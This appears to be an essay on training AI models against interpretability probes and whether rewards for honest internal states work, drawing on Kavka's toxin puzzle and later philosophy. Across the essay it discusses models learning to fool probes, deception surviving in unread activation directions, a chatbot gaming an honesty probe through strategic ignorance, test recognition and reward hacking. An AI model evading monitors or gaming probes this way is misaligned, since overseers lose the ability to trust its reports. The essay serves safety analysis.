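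McGrath agrees that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, but he says fairly simple changes to the method have kept working under substantial pressure. His main example is Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations. Their probe reads a frozen copy of the model and, he reports, still detects hallucinations in the trained model.

In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion of McGrath's essay, one participant argued that selecting parts of the gradient would avoid the usual problem only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part. They can't, so the selection pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

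This objection is weaker for pirate speech than for deception. If a tool misses some of the pirate speech in a text, the model learns it as it would in ordinary training, which does little harm. A filter for deception could be worse than no filter, because it would remove only the kinds that the company's tools can detect. The chatbot might be no more deceptive than before, but the company would find its deception harder to notice. McGrath concedes that current tools miss a lot of the structure in a model's activations, and that a component's meaning can drift during training, which makes the tools out of date.

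The guess-and-check routine he wants to replace also offers some protection. When developers correct a model only after testing its behavior, they put relatively little pressure on its activations to look good. Correcting every step of training would give them far more control, but also far more opportunity to make their tools for reading activations less reliable.

### Keeping a measure in reserve

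To deal with this, McGrath proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. A company tests a finished model thoroughly only once before release, so it can use slower methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says developers should test them extensively before using them on a leading model.

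The plan depends on the two sets being different enough, and two detectors can be too similar in at least two ways. They may share a blind spot from the start. If both classify obedience as honesty, for example, the second can't catch the first's mistake. Or they may start with different weaknesses but get worse together, because training against one also changes what the other measures. A company could find a shared blind spot before training by running both detectors on difficult cases. To find out whether they get worse together, it would have to train a model against one and then test the other, with some independent way of knowing which replies are deceptive.

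A company can hold more monitors in reserve if they read activations than if they read a chain of thought. It can fit extra probes on different examples or at different layers, and fit new ones after training. If training drives a plan out of the written reasoning and into the activations, every monitor that reads the text will miss it. The earlier finding that some models represent deception along nearly a hundred separate directions gives some support to the hope that reserve probes will still detect deception after training. It also means that deception could survive in many directions after training has removed it from one.

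McGrath also cautions that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so several of them might fail at once if a model represented concepts differently. He has more confidence in activation oracles and similar tools because they can express more complicated relationships. That is a plausible reason to expect these tools to keep working, but it isn't evidence that they do.

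Kokotajlo's rule also leaves open what counts as "remotely similar." Two linear probes at neighboring layers are clearly similar. A linear probe and an activation oracle are harder to classify, because they use different methods but read the same activations. Since the rule gives developers no way to measure similarity, the cautious choice for now would be to keep several kinds of measures out of training.

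*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* suggests a different kind of reserve, a version of the model saved before any training on internals. The developer would run its evaluations on that version, trust the new one no more than the old, and make both equally available. This would preserve a model that the tools can still read. But it wouldn't show what the later training changed, and the developer presumably did that training to produce a model that deserved more trust.

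According to the same proposal, the danger works like natural selection. Training on internals removes the bad behaviors that interpretability tools catch, further training for ability creates new ones, and the cycle repeats. Over many cycles, the behaviors that the tools miss survive. If that's right, a single round of training on internals at the end would be safer than many rounds throughout training.

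### Who has to prove what

These conditions would protect the reserved checks only if companies respected them. The commenter who made the argument about looking further back doubted that companies would, writing that in practice they assume a useful method doesn't cause concealment until somebody shows that it does. Anthropic originally trained on the chain of thought, and OpenAI needed a whole paper to make the case against it. The commenter called this burden of proof "completely unreasonable and inverted," and expected companies to treat a profitable method for training on internals the same way.

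Nanda thought the evidence would be easy to get. If Goodfire or anyone else promoted a method without checking for concealment, another researcher could run the check, and he would probably assign it to someone he supervised. But he set a high standard for what would count against the method. Critics would have to show that training had defeated a detector, and also that either the training had failed at its purpose or the detector was useful and important. He thought this had been easier to show for the chain of thought, which anyone can read and is clearly useful.

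Nanda's standard is reasonable for deciding whether to do research, but it puts too much of the burden of proof on critics when a company is deciding whether to use the method on a model that millions of people rely on. If training on internals has gone wrong in the way critics fear, it has damaged the tools they would need to prove it. The company is also better placed to test the method, because it has the model from before and after the training. Nanda does say that finding out how dangerous the method is should be a high priority.

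Nanda had another reason not to worry about research leading to careless use. Leading companies run highly optimized training systems, and he thought adding internals would be such "a massive pain" that nobody would do it without a large benefit. A commenter disagreed and estimated that adding a probe score to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that this version would be "only fairly annoying," though he still thought companies would resist the extra complexity. Engineering difficulty therefore seems to offer the least protection against simple methods like adding a probe score.

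Mowshowitz describes incentives that support the case for a flat ban. Training on a detector quickly makes a model look better, while much of the long-term harm falls on other people. A company under pressure can usually persuade itself that it has met a list of conditions, but a flat ban is harder to reinterpret. However, it would also rule out methods that turn out to be safe and useful.

Critics suspected that Goodfire would earn its money by helping leading companies train on internals, while Nanda doubted that this was its main plan. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would evaluate the company's models and safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four credible partners but thought the arrangement fell short of what OpenAI had promised. Goodfire now develops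 interpretability for training and also assesses another company's models, so it has its own reasons to keep its training tools separate from its assessment tools.

### Whether there is a check worth protecting

The argument for keeping internals in reserve depends on their being a good check, and early in 2026 Nanda wasn't convinced that they were. He said he trusted none of the existing lie detectors. Anthropic had only recently begun mentioning interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and he regarded its use there as experimental and not essential to the audits. In the comments he added that researchers hadn't yet shown that internals were useful for anything important, apart from probes that detect misuse.

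The evidence has changed since then. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a 2026 summary of recent research, describes a tool that translates activations into readable text. In the pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed that the model sometimes recognized a test without saying so. This is close to what Nanda hoped to learn from internals, and it came from an audit rather than from training. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating at a task). The company built probes that detect the signal as it happens.

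Jack Lindsey goes further in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), his December account of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. He says that present-day safety work needs interpretability. Investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, saying that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

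Lindsey also explains that internals are becoming more important as a check because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A company that trained on activations and kept the chain of thought out of training as a check would be relying on a check that is getting weaker anyway.

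Nanda's doubts were reasonable when he wrote, but they now provide less support for training on internals. He had asked critics to show that the tools at risk were useful, and Anthropic uses them daily. It is unclear whether training on a simple probe would damage them, since a tool that translates activations into text might still work on a model that had learned to get past a linear probe. Nanda said he didn't know the answer to a version of this question, about activation oracles, and wanted researchers to test it.

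## The view that a reward for an attitude cannot be followed

People on both sides of that dispute expect training to push a model toward whatever internal state earns the reward. But some philosophers have argued that if someone offers you money for a belief or an intention, you can't adopt it just for the money. Their examples are about people who hear an offer and think it over, so the argument applies to a model only if the model does something similar.

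### The billionaire's offer

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines that an eccentric billionaire offers you a million dollars to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day, but it wouldn't threaten your life or have any lasting effects. A brain scanner, which you have no doubt works, will check for the intention at midnight. If you have it, the billionaire pays you tomorrow morning, and you are then free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

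Planning to form the intention, collect the million and then skip the toxin won't work, because someone who plans to skip the toxin doesn't intend to drink it. Deciding to have the intention tonight and drop it in the morning is the same plan, and Kavka says that at most you would then intend to intend. You might decide to accept that you will have to drink the toxin, since a million dollars is worth a day of illness. But drinking it doesn't affect whether you get the money, which by that afternoon will either be in your account or not.

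Your son suggests committing yourself in advance. You could promise someone who would never release you that you will drink, sign an agreement to give everything you own, including the million, to your least favorite political party if you don't, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Any of these would give you a reason to drink, so you could then intend to do it. But the contract forbids such arrangements. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or making yourself forget the facts that make drinking pointless. Promising yourself wouldn't help either, because you don't take pride in always keeping promises to yourself.

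You can't conclude from past offers that only people who drink get paid, because you are the first person to receive the offer or, in another version, because past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

### Why you can't intend to drink

In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. You get the million only if, at midnight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.
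2. You can't intend to do something if you see no reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
3. When the time for drinking comes, you will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking can't change that.
4. Nothing else speaks in favor of drinking, because the contract forbids side bets and similar devices, and a day of illness speaks against it.
5. At midnight you know all this.
6. So at midnight you see no reason to drink and a substantial reason not to.
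7. So you can't intend to drink, and you don't get the million.

Raising the prize to a billion dollars would make the intention more valuable to you, but it wouldn't make drinking any more worthwhile. Suppose a day of illness is as bad for you as losing c dollars. With a prize of 1,000,000 dollars, drinking leaves you with 1,000,000 − c instead of 1,000,000 if you have the money, and with −c instead of 0 if you don't. Drinking makes you worse off by c in both cases, whatever the size of the prize.

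The step most open to dispute is the claim that an intention needs a reason for the act. Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting, meaning things you value about the act or its consequences. He argues that these reasons limit what you can intend, much as evidence limits what you can believe, so your intentions are only partly up to you. If an intention were instead a command to yourself, you could just give the command at midnight. You would gladly drink the toxin if drinking it earned the million, so fear of the toxin isn't the obstacle.

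He concludes cautiously that you can't form the intention, or would find it extremely difficult. He allows that under enough pressure you might, for example, drink for no reason or lose your correct belief that drinking is unnecessary. The argument therefore applies best to an agent that stays rational and well informed. David Gauthier and others think that even such an agent can form the intention.

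It's also unclear how strong the reasons against the act have to be. The philosopher John Broome replaced the toxin with a glass of water, which people will drink for almost no reason. Pamela Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, allows that you might decide tonight to drink the water tomorrow on a whim, and so collect the money. But she grows less confident as she thinks about it, because the slightest reason against drinking, or a change of mood, would stop you tomorrow, and she isn't sure that whims last overnight.

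Ulrike Heuer (2018), in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, explains the puzzle differently. She thinks you can't rationally intend to do something you believe you won't do, and you know you won't drink the toxin. Intending to do something doesn't require believing that you *will* do it, since people sincerely make New Year's resolutions without being sure they'll keep them.

The two explanations could have different implications for an agent that is bad at predicting itself. If it has no idea whether it will drink, it doesn't believe that it won't, so it meets Heuer's condition. But it sees no reason to drink, so on Kavka's account it still can't intend to. Language models might be such agents, since they endorse thinking before acting and then often recommend impulsive actions.

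### The demon and the saucer of mud

Suppose a demon will torture you unless you prefer a saucer of mud to a good dinner. The threat gives you an excellent reason to want this preference, but it doesn't make the mud any better. You could eat the mud, but you'd be doing it out of fear rather than preference. Philosophers call the threat the wrong kind of reason for preferring mud, because it makes the preference useful but not fitting.

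The demon examples in this debate began as an objection to a theory of value. On that theory, a thing is valuable if its other properties give people reasons to admire it, desire it or favor it in some similar way. This absurdly implies that a demon could make a worthless object valuable by threatening everyone who doesn't admire it. As Heuer explains, the theory's defenders have to exclude the threat as a reason, but they can't do so by counting only the reasons that come from the object's value. That would be circular, since value is what they are trying to explain.

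Derek Parfit distinguished object-given reasons, which come from what an attitude is about, from state-given reasons, which come from the benefit of having the attitude. Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, gives the example of wanting to win tonight's game. You have an object-given reason to want to win if your team has to win to reach the championships, and a state-given reason if your teammates would be offended to learn that you don't care. The billionaire's million is a state-given reason to intend to drink the toxin.

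Hieronymi shows that state-given reasons aren't always the wrong kind. Suppose you are hiring someone to run a propaganda campaign, and you notice that it would be pleasant to believe a certain candidate is the best, and that she has made you feel this way. The benefit of having the belief is now evidence that it's true, because it shows her skill at propaganda. Conversely, a fact about the object of an attitude can be the wrong kind of reason for it, as when a demon demands that you admire him for his determination to punish you if you don't.

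Others deny that the demon has given you a reason to prefer the mud. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, argues that some so-called reasons for an attitude are only reasons to want the attitude or to try to acquire it. Hieronymi has some sympathy for this view but thinks it needs an explanation. If a reason is anything that counts in favor of something, the benefits of a belief seem to be reasons to believe it, just as the benefits of a lecture are reasons to attend. Renaming the reason also doesn't solve the main puzzle, which is why we can't form a belief for the sake of its benefits. As Heuer (2018) points out in *Reasons to Intend*, even someone who mistakenly thought a benefit was a proper reason to believe something couldn't form the belief for that reason.

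### Attitudes that settle a question

Hieronymi's own explanation uses a different definition of a reason, as a consideration that bears on a question. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he committed the murder. If the mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that he did, and you are a terrible liar, believing in his guilt would save your life. That benefit bears on whether the belief would be good to have, but not on whether he did it.

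Some attitudes consist in having settled a question. If you conclude that the butler did it, you already believe he did, and there is no further step at which you could fail. Likewise, if you decide to drink something, you already intend to drink it. If you find the mob's threat convincing, you settle a different question by concluding that it would be good to believe the butler guilty. You might then plan to acquire that belief, but you haven't changed your mind about whether he did it.

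The million dollars likewise settles whether an intention to drink would be good to have, but it doesn't bear on whether to drink. If the offer convinces you, you will only intend to get yourself to intend to drink, which is also all that the plan to change your mind in the morning achieved.

Hieronymi thinks no amount of willpower could change this. She tests the claim on the Credamites, a people invented by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who can will themselves to believe something because it would be good to believe it, and who then forget how they came by the belief. She argues that they have only found a very fast way of acting on themselves. While a Credamite is producing the belief, he can explain only why he wants it. Once he has it, people can ask him what shows that it's true, and he can't answer by giving his reasons for wanting it. In an ordinary action, such as going to the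 store for milk, your reason for wanting the milk also explains why you are standing in line.

Nishi Shah has offered a rival explanation, in which the concept of an intention includes the standard that only reasons for acting can justify an intention. Heuer objects that people can violate standards. Such a standard would make it wrong to intend something for the money, but it wouldn't explain why you can't. Hieronymi's account avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on a rule that someone could break. On her account, you can't form the intention by thinking about the money because that doesn't settle the question of whether to drink.

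Hieronymi's account is less complete for attitudes such as admiration and trust, where it's harder to say which question a person settles in forming them. She expects that philosophers will have to work this out one attitude at a time. An honest state in a chatbot would probably include an intention to tell the customer what it believes, and the question is clear for intentions.

The account also doesn't cover some mental states. If somebody pays you to, you can imagine that there is no heaven, suppose something for the sake of argument or try to remember where you put your keys. Hieronymi compares these states to actions. So it matters what a probe detects. If an "honesty" probe responds whenever a model represents the idea of honesty, the model could imagine an honest shop assistant for the sake of the reward, and might earn it without being honest.

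### Earning the reward by acting

You can sometimes earn a reward for an intention by doing what you're supposed to intend. Heuer imagines a demon who will torture her unless she intends to swallow a saucer of mud, though he doesn't care whether she swallows it. She can avoid the torture by swallowing the mud intentionally, because she will then have had the intention he demanded. Similarly, if a friend cares more about whether you intend to come to her party than about whether you show up, you can reassure her by coming.

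Hieronymi gives a similar example. If someone in a bar offers you five dollars to intend to down a whiskey, you can form the intention by deciding to down it. If he offers you five dollars to intend to jump out of a second-story window, you can't earn it this way, because five dollars isn't enough to make you jump.

A million dollars would be more than enough to make you drink the toxin, so the size of the reward doesn't explain the toxin puzzle. Hieronymi thinks the delay between the reward and the drinking does. In the bar, you can have the intention by drinking the whiskey while the offer is still open. In the toxin case, the scanner takes its reading and the billionaire pays or doesn't pay long before you could drink.

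Heuer goes further and denies that a single distinction between right and wrong kinds of reasons covers both beliefs and intentions. You can rationally swallow the mud to satisfy the demon. But if he demanded that you believe the mud was chocolate, you would have no rational way to form that belief, because nothing you could do to the mud would make it chocolate. Heuer still agrees with Hieronymi about the toxin.

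The benefit of an intention can even be an ordinary reason to form it. Heuer describes Carl, who is on a diet when a friend gives him a box of Belgian chocolates. Unless he forms an intention not to eat them, he'll finish the box without thinking. His reason for forming the intention is that having it will help him, so the reason is state-given. He has no trouble following it, because he also has a reason not to eat the chocolates.

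### What a paid agent can still do

Kavka had to rule out several ways of winning the million, some with the contract and one with a perfect scanner. A company that rewards its chatbot's internal states has neither such a contract nor a perfect scanner, so it should consider what happens when the chatbot can earn its reward in those ways.

Hieronymi distinguishes two kinds of control over our own attitudes. In evaluative control, your belief changes as you reconsider a question. If you learn that you'll be driving to the airport at rush hour, for example, you reconsider how long the drive will take. In managerial control, you treat a belief as an object to move where you want it, like a coffee cup. She calls this manipulative control when you produce the attitude without giving yourself good reasons for it, as in hypnosis or reading only the arguments on one side.

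Self-manipulation in this sense may produce the real attitude. If the hypnotist succeeds, you will intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will correctly detect that intention. But the attitude may be hard to maintain. It can clash with your other beliefs, a state Hieronymi considers possible but unstable, unless you avoid whatever would undermine it. This is why the Credamites need to forget how they got their beliefs. If someone tells a Credamite how he got his belief, he either rejects the explanation or loses the belief.

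Suppose the kettle company rewards its chatbot whenever the probe finds no deception. The chatbot could avoid opening the service bulletin and then sincerely tell the customer that it knows of no faults. The probe would correctly report no deception. A more accurate probe wouldn't help, because the chatbot is in the rewarded state. The company would do better to paste the bulletin into the conversation just before the customer asks. If the chatbot's honesty depended on not knowing about the latch, it would probably now deny the fault deceptively or find an excuse to disregard the bulletin.

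A chatbot can earn the reward without having the attitude if it can produce whatever the probe responds to. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, muttering "I will drink that toxin" would earn the prize if the scanner detected muttering, but Kavka rules this out by making the scanner perfect. Real probes make mistakes, like the lie detector that probably tracked obedience instead of truth. Earning the reward this way is concealment, and a better probe would help prevent it.

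**Finding real reasons for the act.** You could also earn the million by making it worthwhile to drink the toxin, as your son suggested. Hieronymi gives an example from nuclear deterrence. Suppose an intention to retaliate would deter an attack, but you see no reason to retaliate once the attack has happened. You could rig your bombs to explode on your own soil unless you launch them at the attacker. You would then have a very good reason to retaliate, so you could sincerely intend to.

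An agent can also discover reasons that already existed. In Hieronymi's example, you can't sleep because you are worried about whether your friends got home safely through a storm. You would sleep better if you believed they had, so you call them. Your wish to sleep is a reason to call, but only their answering the phone gives you a reason to believe they are safe. A reward could similarly prompt a chatbot to look for reasons to be honest. It might notice that a kettle with a loose lid could scald a customer. It would then intend to be honest because of that danger, not because of the reward.

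This is the outcome the company wants, but the search could also turn into self-manipulation. You might decide not to call in case nobody answers, and tell yourself that your friends are careful drivers. The difference between an honest search and self-manipulation is whether you would have accepted bad news. A company that rewards its chatbot for being confident in its answers faces the same problem. The chatbot could check the bulletin and become confident of the truth, or it could stop looking as soon as it felt sure.

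### When the puzzle applies

The toxin puzzle arises only when three conditions hold together:

- The reward is for the state, and the later act can't affect it.
- As the agent sees it, the act isn't worth doing for any other reason.
- The agent knows both of these things.

If the act can still earn the reward, you can do what you did in the bar and drink the whiskey. If you misread the contract and think the billionaire pays only people who drink, you'll intend to drink, and you'll be a millionaire when you wake up.

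The remaining condition is the most important one for a developer. In Heuer's example, Paul is taking a new love interest to the cinema tomorrow and is very nervous. Knowing that his friend Ellie intended to come too would calm him now. Ellie has no interest in the film and thinks her presence there wouldn't help him. Her intention would help Paul, but she can't form it for that reason. She could promise him that she'll come, or deceive herself into thinking she'd like the film. But if she would quite like to see it, she can intend to go, and calming Paul can be the deciding reason.

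Heuer says that calming Paul could even be Ellie's reason to go at all. That is plausible if the film is worth an evening and Ellie is only choosing when to see it. It's less plausible if, apart from Paul, she would rather stay home. By tomorrow night her intention will already have calmed Paul, so she can foresee that she won't go. Heuer's own explanation of the toxin puzzle implies that she then can't intend to go. So it probably isn't enough for the act to be slightly attractive. The agent has to expect that it will still seem worth doing after the reward is settled.

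The kettle chatbot shows what this means for rewards for honest states. Suppose it weighs reasons and knows how the company scores it. The company reads its activations when the customer says hello, and gives it a reward of 4 if it intends to be honest about any faults. Nothing it says later changes the reward. When the customer asks about faults, keeping her happy is worth 5 to the chatbot.

If the chatbot sees no value in telling her the truth, this is the toxin puzzle. It knows at the start that it will deny the fault, so it can't intend to be honest. The result is the same if telling the truth is worth 3 to it and denying the fault is worth 5. Adding the reward would raise the 3 to 7, but the chatbot will already have earned or missed the reward by the time it answers. It will then compare 3 with 5 and deny the fault, as it can foresee. If telling the truth is worth 6, it can sincerely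 intend to be honest, and it earns the reward without any self-manipulation. The reward doesn't create this intention, though it could settle a tie if both answers were worth 5, or lead the chatbot to think about scalded customers and so value the truth more.

The company could avoid the puzzle more easily by taking the reading while the chatbot answers. Being honest would then earn the reward, so a chatbot that valued the truth at only 3 would compare 7 with 5 and admit the fault. But it would be honest for the sake of the reward, and when it knew that no probe was reading it, it would go back to comparing 3 with 5.

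Both versions assume that the company makes the chatbot an offer. In ordinary training, the developer scores a state and adjusts the model's parameters, whether or not the model knows about the score. Hieronymi separates believing something for a reason from being caused to believe it, as when a threat frightens you so much that you find yourself believing what the person making it wants. A training step might cause an honest intention in a similar way, or as a hypnotist would, and the toxin puzzle doesn't show that this is impossible. The puzzle applies to a model that knows what its developer rewards and decides what to do about it.

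## The view that a reward for an attitude can be followed

Some philosophers think you could win Kavka's million without hypnosis or side bets. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, distinguishes three ways they could argue for this. They could show directly that you can intend to drink the toxin. They could show that you can drink it and that people can intend anything they can do. Or they could show that drinking it is rational and that people can intend anything it would be rational for them to do. Levy calls this last strategy the rationalist solution. He considers it the most popular among philosophers, but he thinks it fails.

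You could win the million in one of these ways without showing that a reward can produce an attitude. If you have found a good reason to drink the toxin, that reason explains your intention, just as one of your son's side bets would. Kavka and Hieronymi can accept this. They are wrong only if the million leads you to intend to drink while you see no more point in drinking than before. So the question for each proposal is whether the agent responds to the reward or has changed what it has reason to do.

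### Carrying out the best plan

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbor's a week later. She'll help you only if she expects you to help her in return. But you are about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, you don't care about her, and you're a poor liar. Suppose you would gain 10 from her help and lose 4 by returning it. Once she has helped, you can leave with 10 or stay to help her and end up with 6, so you'll leave. She can tell that you will, so she doesn't help, and you get 0.

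Gauthier thinks you are mistaken about your reasons. He judges a way of deliberating by its whole effect on your life, including the actions it makes possible as well as those it recommends. If you deliberate in a way that leads you to return help, you can sincerely assure your neighbor that you will, and you end up with 6 instead of 0. That makes both this way of deliberating and the actions it selects rational, even when those actions leave you worse off from then on. You would do better still if you gave a sincere assurance and later broke it. That can happen, but you can't plan it, because an assurance you plan to break isn't sincere.

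He thinks you should keep a commitment if, when the time comes, you expect keeping it to leave you better off than if you had made no commitment. Otherwise, you may break it. If you promise to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise, because you'd have done better never to make it. But if you offer $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100, as long as the thing is worth that much to you.

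Levy works through the toxin case on these terms. Let a day of illness again be as bad for you as losing c dollars. You get 1,000,000 − c if you intend to drink and then drink, and 0 if you never intend to drink. Intending to drink and then changing your mind would give you the full million, but you can't choose that as a plan. So as long as c is below a million, the best available plan includes drinking. The next afternoon you apply Gauthier's test. Drinking leaves you with 1,000,000 − c, and without the commitment you would have had 0, so you drink. You can foresee this at midnight, so you can intend to drink.

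Kavka would compare 1,000,000 − c with 1,000,000, because the money is already in the bank. He and Gauthier agree on all the numbers, but disagree about whether to compare drinking with not drinking that afternoon or with how your life would have gone without the plan.

Edward McClennen defended a similar view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). As Levy explains his terms, a myopic planner thinks only about what she wants tonight, which is to win the million. A sophisticated planner also predicts what she'll want tomorrow, realizes she won't want to drink, and so can't form the intention. A resolute planner adopts the best plan and then carries it out by force of will. A sophisticated planner can sometimes get the same benefits by binding herself to the plan, but she has to give up more than a resolute planner does, and Kavka's contract forbids such arrangements anyway.

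On both proposals, the reward changes what you have reason to do. Gauthier accepts that nobody can intend something she considers fundamentally irrational, but he denies that drinking is irrational, since it belongs to the best plan you could have chosen. If the prize were smaller than c, the plan wouldn't be worth making and you would have no reason to drink. Hieronymi thinks you form an intention by settling whether to do something. Gauthier's agent does this, but counts last night's prize among the considerations that settle the question.

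### Whether a good plan can contain a bad step

Levy objects that a rational plan may include an irrational action. Gauthier calls the plan rational because it turns out better than having no plan. By the same standard, Levy argues, drinking is irrational because it turns out worse than not drinking. Gauthier needs to explain why we should judge a plan by its results but a step by the plan it belongs to.

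Gauthier offers the beginnings of an argument for this view. On the ordinary view, a rational person might do best by making herself irrational, for example by convincing herself that she ought to help her neighbor when she has no reason to. Gauthier thinks we shouldn't accept an account of rational deliberation that defeats its own aim if another account doesn't. He suspects people tolerate the ordinary view because they compare actions with beliefs. A useful belief can be false, since its truth doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, but he thinks there is no comparable standard for single actions.

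This shows that people who deliberated as Gauthier recommends would often do better, but it doesn't clearly show that they'd be right to drink the toxin. Levy points out that the benefits of accepting a principle aren't evidence that it's true, and he can quote Gauthier, who wrote in 1998 that reflecting on the benefits of believing you have a reason to drink seems irrelevant to whether you have one. Gauthier's best answer is probably that acting rationally consists in following the way of deliberating that serves you best, but someone who finds it obvious that you shouldn't drink won't accept that.

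Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, develops the point with a case in which all the benefits lie in the past. Suppose you became someone who ignores threats, and you would have died some time ago if you hadn't. Now someone threatens to blow you up unless you hand over a coconut. Your disposition has gained you more than you're about to lose, so Gauthier's view implies that you should keep the coconut and die. Parfit grants that such loyalty has some appeal for promises. But the recipient of a promise relies on it, and the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink.

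Levy argues that even if your intention was a promise to yourself, any obligation it creates is practical, not moral, because you made the promise to get rich. The promise was meant to serve your interests, and by tomorrow afternoon you'll serve them better by not drinking the toxin.

Alfred Mele devoted much of *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) to criticizing how Gauthier and McClennen connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it. He had already suggested why resolute planners wouldn't refute Kavka in a note to *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992). There he imagines strong-willed people with a heroic commitment to doing whatever they intend. They could perhaps intend tonight to drink the toxin, and rely on the commitment to make them drink it tomorrow. But the commitment would give them a reason to drink. To exclude such people, Mele adds a condition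 to the billionaire's contract that at midnight you must be convinced you'll have no reason to drink.

### The man who will drink it anyway

Mele thinks it is possible to win even under this stricter contract. He begins with Fred, who arranges for the toxin to be put in his afternoon tea and for himself to forget about it by then. At midnight, Fred intends to drink the toxin by accident the next afternoon. His intention doesn't rest on a reason to drink it, since he sees none. But the contract rules out forgetting, and Fred won't drink the toxin intentionally.

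His brother Ted does better. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any nonlethal toxin that comes near him, if necessary by mistake or in his sleep. Ted's only choice is whether to drink it intentionally, and he doesn't care whether he does. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, which he would do only for a reason.

When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he'll be ill tomorrow in any case, so he might as well be rich too. He plans to stir the toxin into a milkshake and drink it at 12:01 p.m. Drinking it intentionally is no better than drinking it by accident, but people can choose between equally good options by tossing a coin, and Ted chooses on the basis of the million instead. By the next day he has no reason to drink the toxin. He has no reason to drop his intention either, since he'd end up drinking it anyway, so he drinks it intentionally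 and for no reason.

The reward of a million gives Ted no reason to drink, yet it leads him to form an intention to drink and carry it out. If the story is coherent, it's a counterexample to the view that you can intend to do something only because of considerations that bear on doing it.

Mele's case is narrow, as he says himself. It covers only people who are convinced that they'll do something whether or not they intend to, so the reward changes what Ted intends without changing whether he drinks. Kavka suggested a less fanciful example to Mele. A president might be convinced that a nuclear attack would inevitably bring retaliation, because the surviving generals would ignore any order to hold back. He could then form the intention to retaliate in order to deter an attack, even though he sees nothing to gain by retaliating.

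Mele's explanation of why the rest of us fail is close to Heuer's. You can't intend to do something if you are convinced that you won't try. You know that you'll have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so you're convinced that you won't try, but Ted isn't. On this account, a lack of reasons prevents an intention only by making you expect that you won't act.

### Benefits that people do follow

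Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, collects more ordinary cases in which people form an intention for the sake of having it. You might choose the option you're most likely to stick with, so your actions will match your plans. You might decide today between two options for next month, so you can stop thinking about them and get on with something important. If people can do this, the trouble with the billionaire's offer can't simply be that you would be considering the benefits of having an intention.

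Rudy-Hiller traces the obstacle to your motives. He separates normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which explain what moved the agent to do it. People are often moved by reasons that don't justify what they do. Weak-willed people intend to do things they think they shouldn't, and some people are drawn to a thing because it's bad, so an intention doesn't require a justification. His principle is that you can't intend to do something if you believe that, when the time comes, you'll have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. You don't need to have an explanation ready, as long as you don't believe that there won't be one.

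Most people offered the toxin would believe that. Ted wouldn't, because he knows that tomorrow he'll still have his intention and no reason to drop it. Rudy-Hiller counts the intention itself as Ted's motive. He admits that this isn't easy to accept, and compares Ted to willful people who do something merely because they have decided to.

Rudy-Hiller answers the objection that Ted can only predict that he'll drink, not intend to, with the example of Laura, who has Tourette syndrome and feels the urge to curse grow during a boring philosophy talk. She knows she'll curse within a minute, so she decides to do it now, perhaps to gain a sense of control or to make the talk stop. This is a convincing example of intending something inevitable. But Laura has reasons to curse when she does, so the example doesn't show that she could form the intention to win a prize offered for the intention alone.

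If an intention can supply its own motive, it's also unclear why yours couldn't. The difference must be that you, unlike Ted, would have an excellent reason to drop the intention once you had been paid. Your problem is then that you know the intention wouldn't last. It might last in someone stubborn enough to drink the toxin merely because she had decided to, and Rudy-Hiller's principle wouldn't exclude her if she knew this about herself.

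In his everyday cases, people do respond to the benefits of an intention, but they already have some reason to choose each option they're considering. The benefit affects when they decide, or which of several acceptable options they choose. Heuer's Ellie is similar. She can form the intention to go to the cinema in order to calm Paul if she'd quite like to see the film.

*In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend* (Morauta 2010) examines an argument that Morauta thinks makes many people uneasy about such cases. The first premise is that a fact is a reason for you to intend something only if you could intend it for that reason. The second is that you could never intend something for a reason that isn't also a reason to do it. Together they imply that the million isn't a reason to intend to drink.

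Morauta has doubts about the first premise. If Will loves surprise parties and one is waiting for him next door, he seems to have a reason to go there. But he can't go for that reason, because the party wouldn't be a surprise if he knew about it. By analogy, the million might be a reason to intend to drink even if nobody could follow it, which would matter to a theory of reasons but wouldn't help you get the money.

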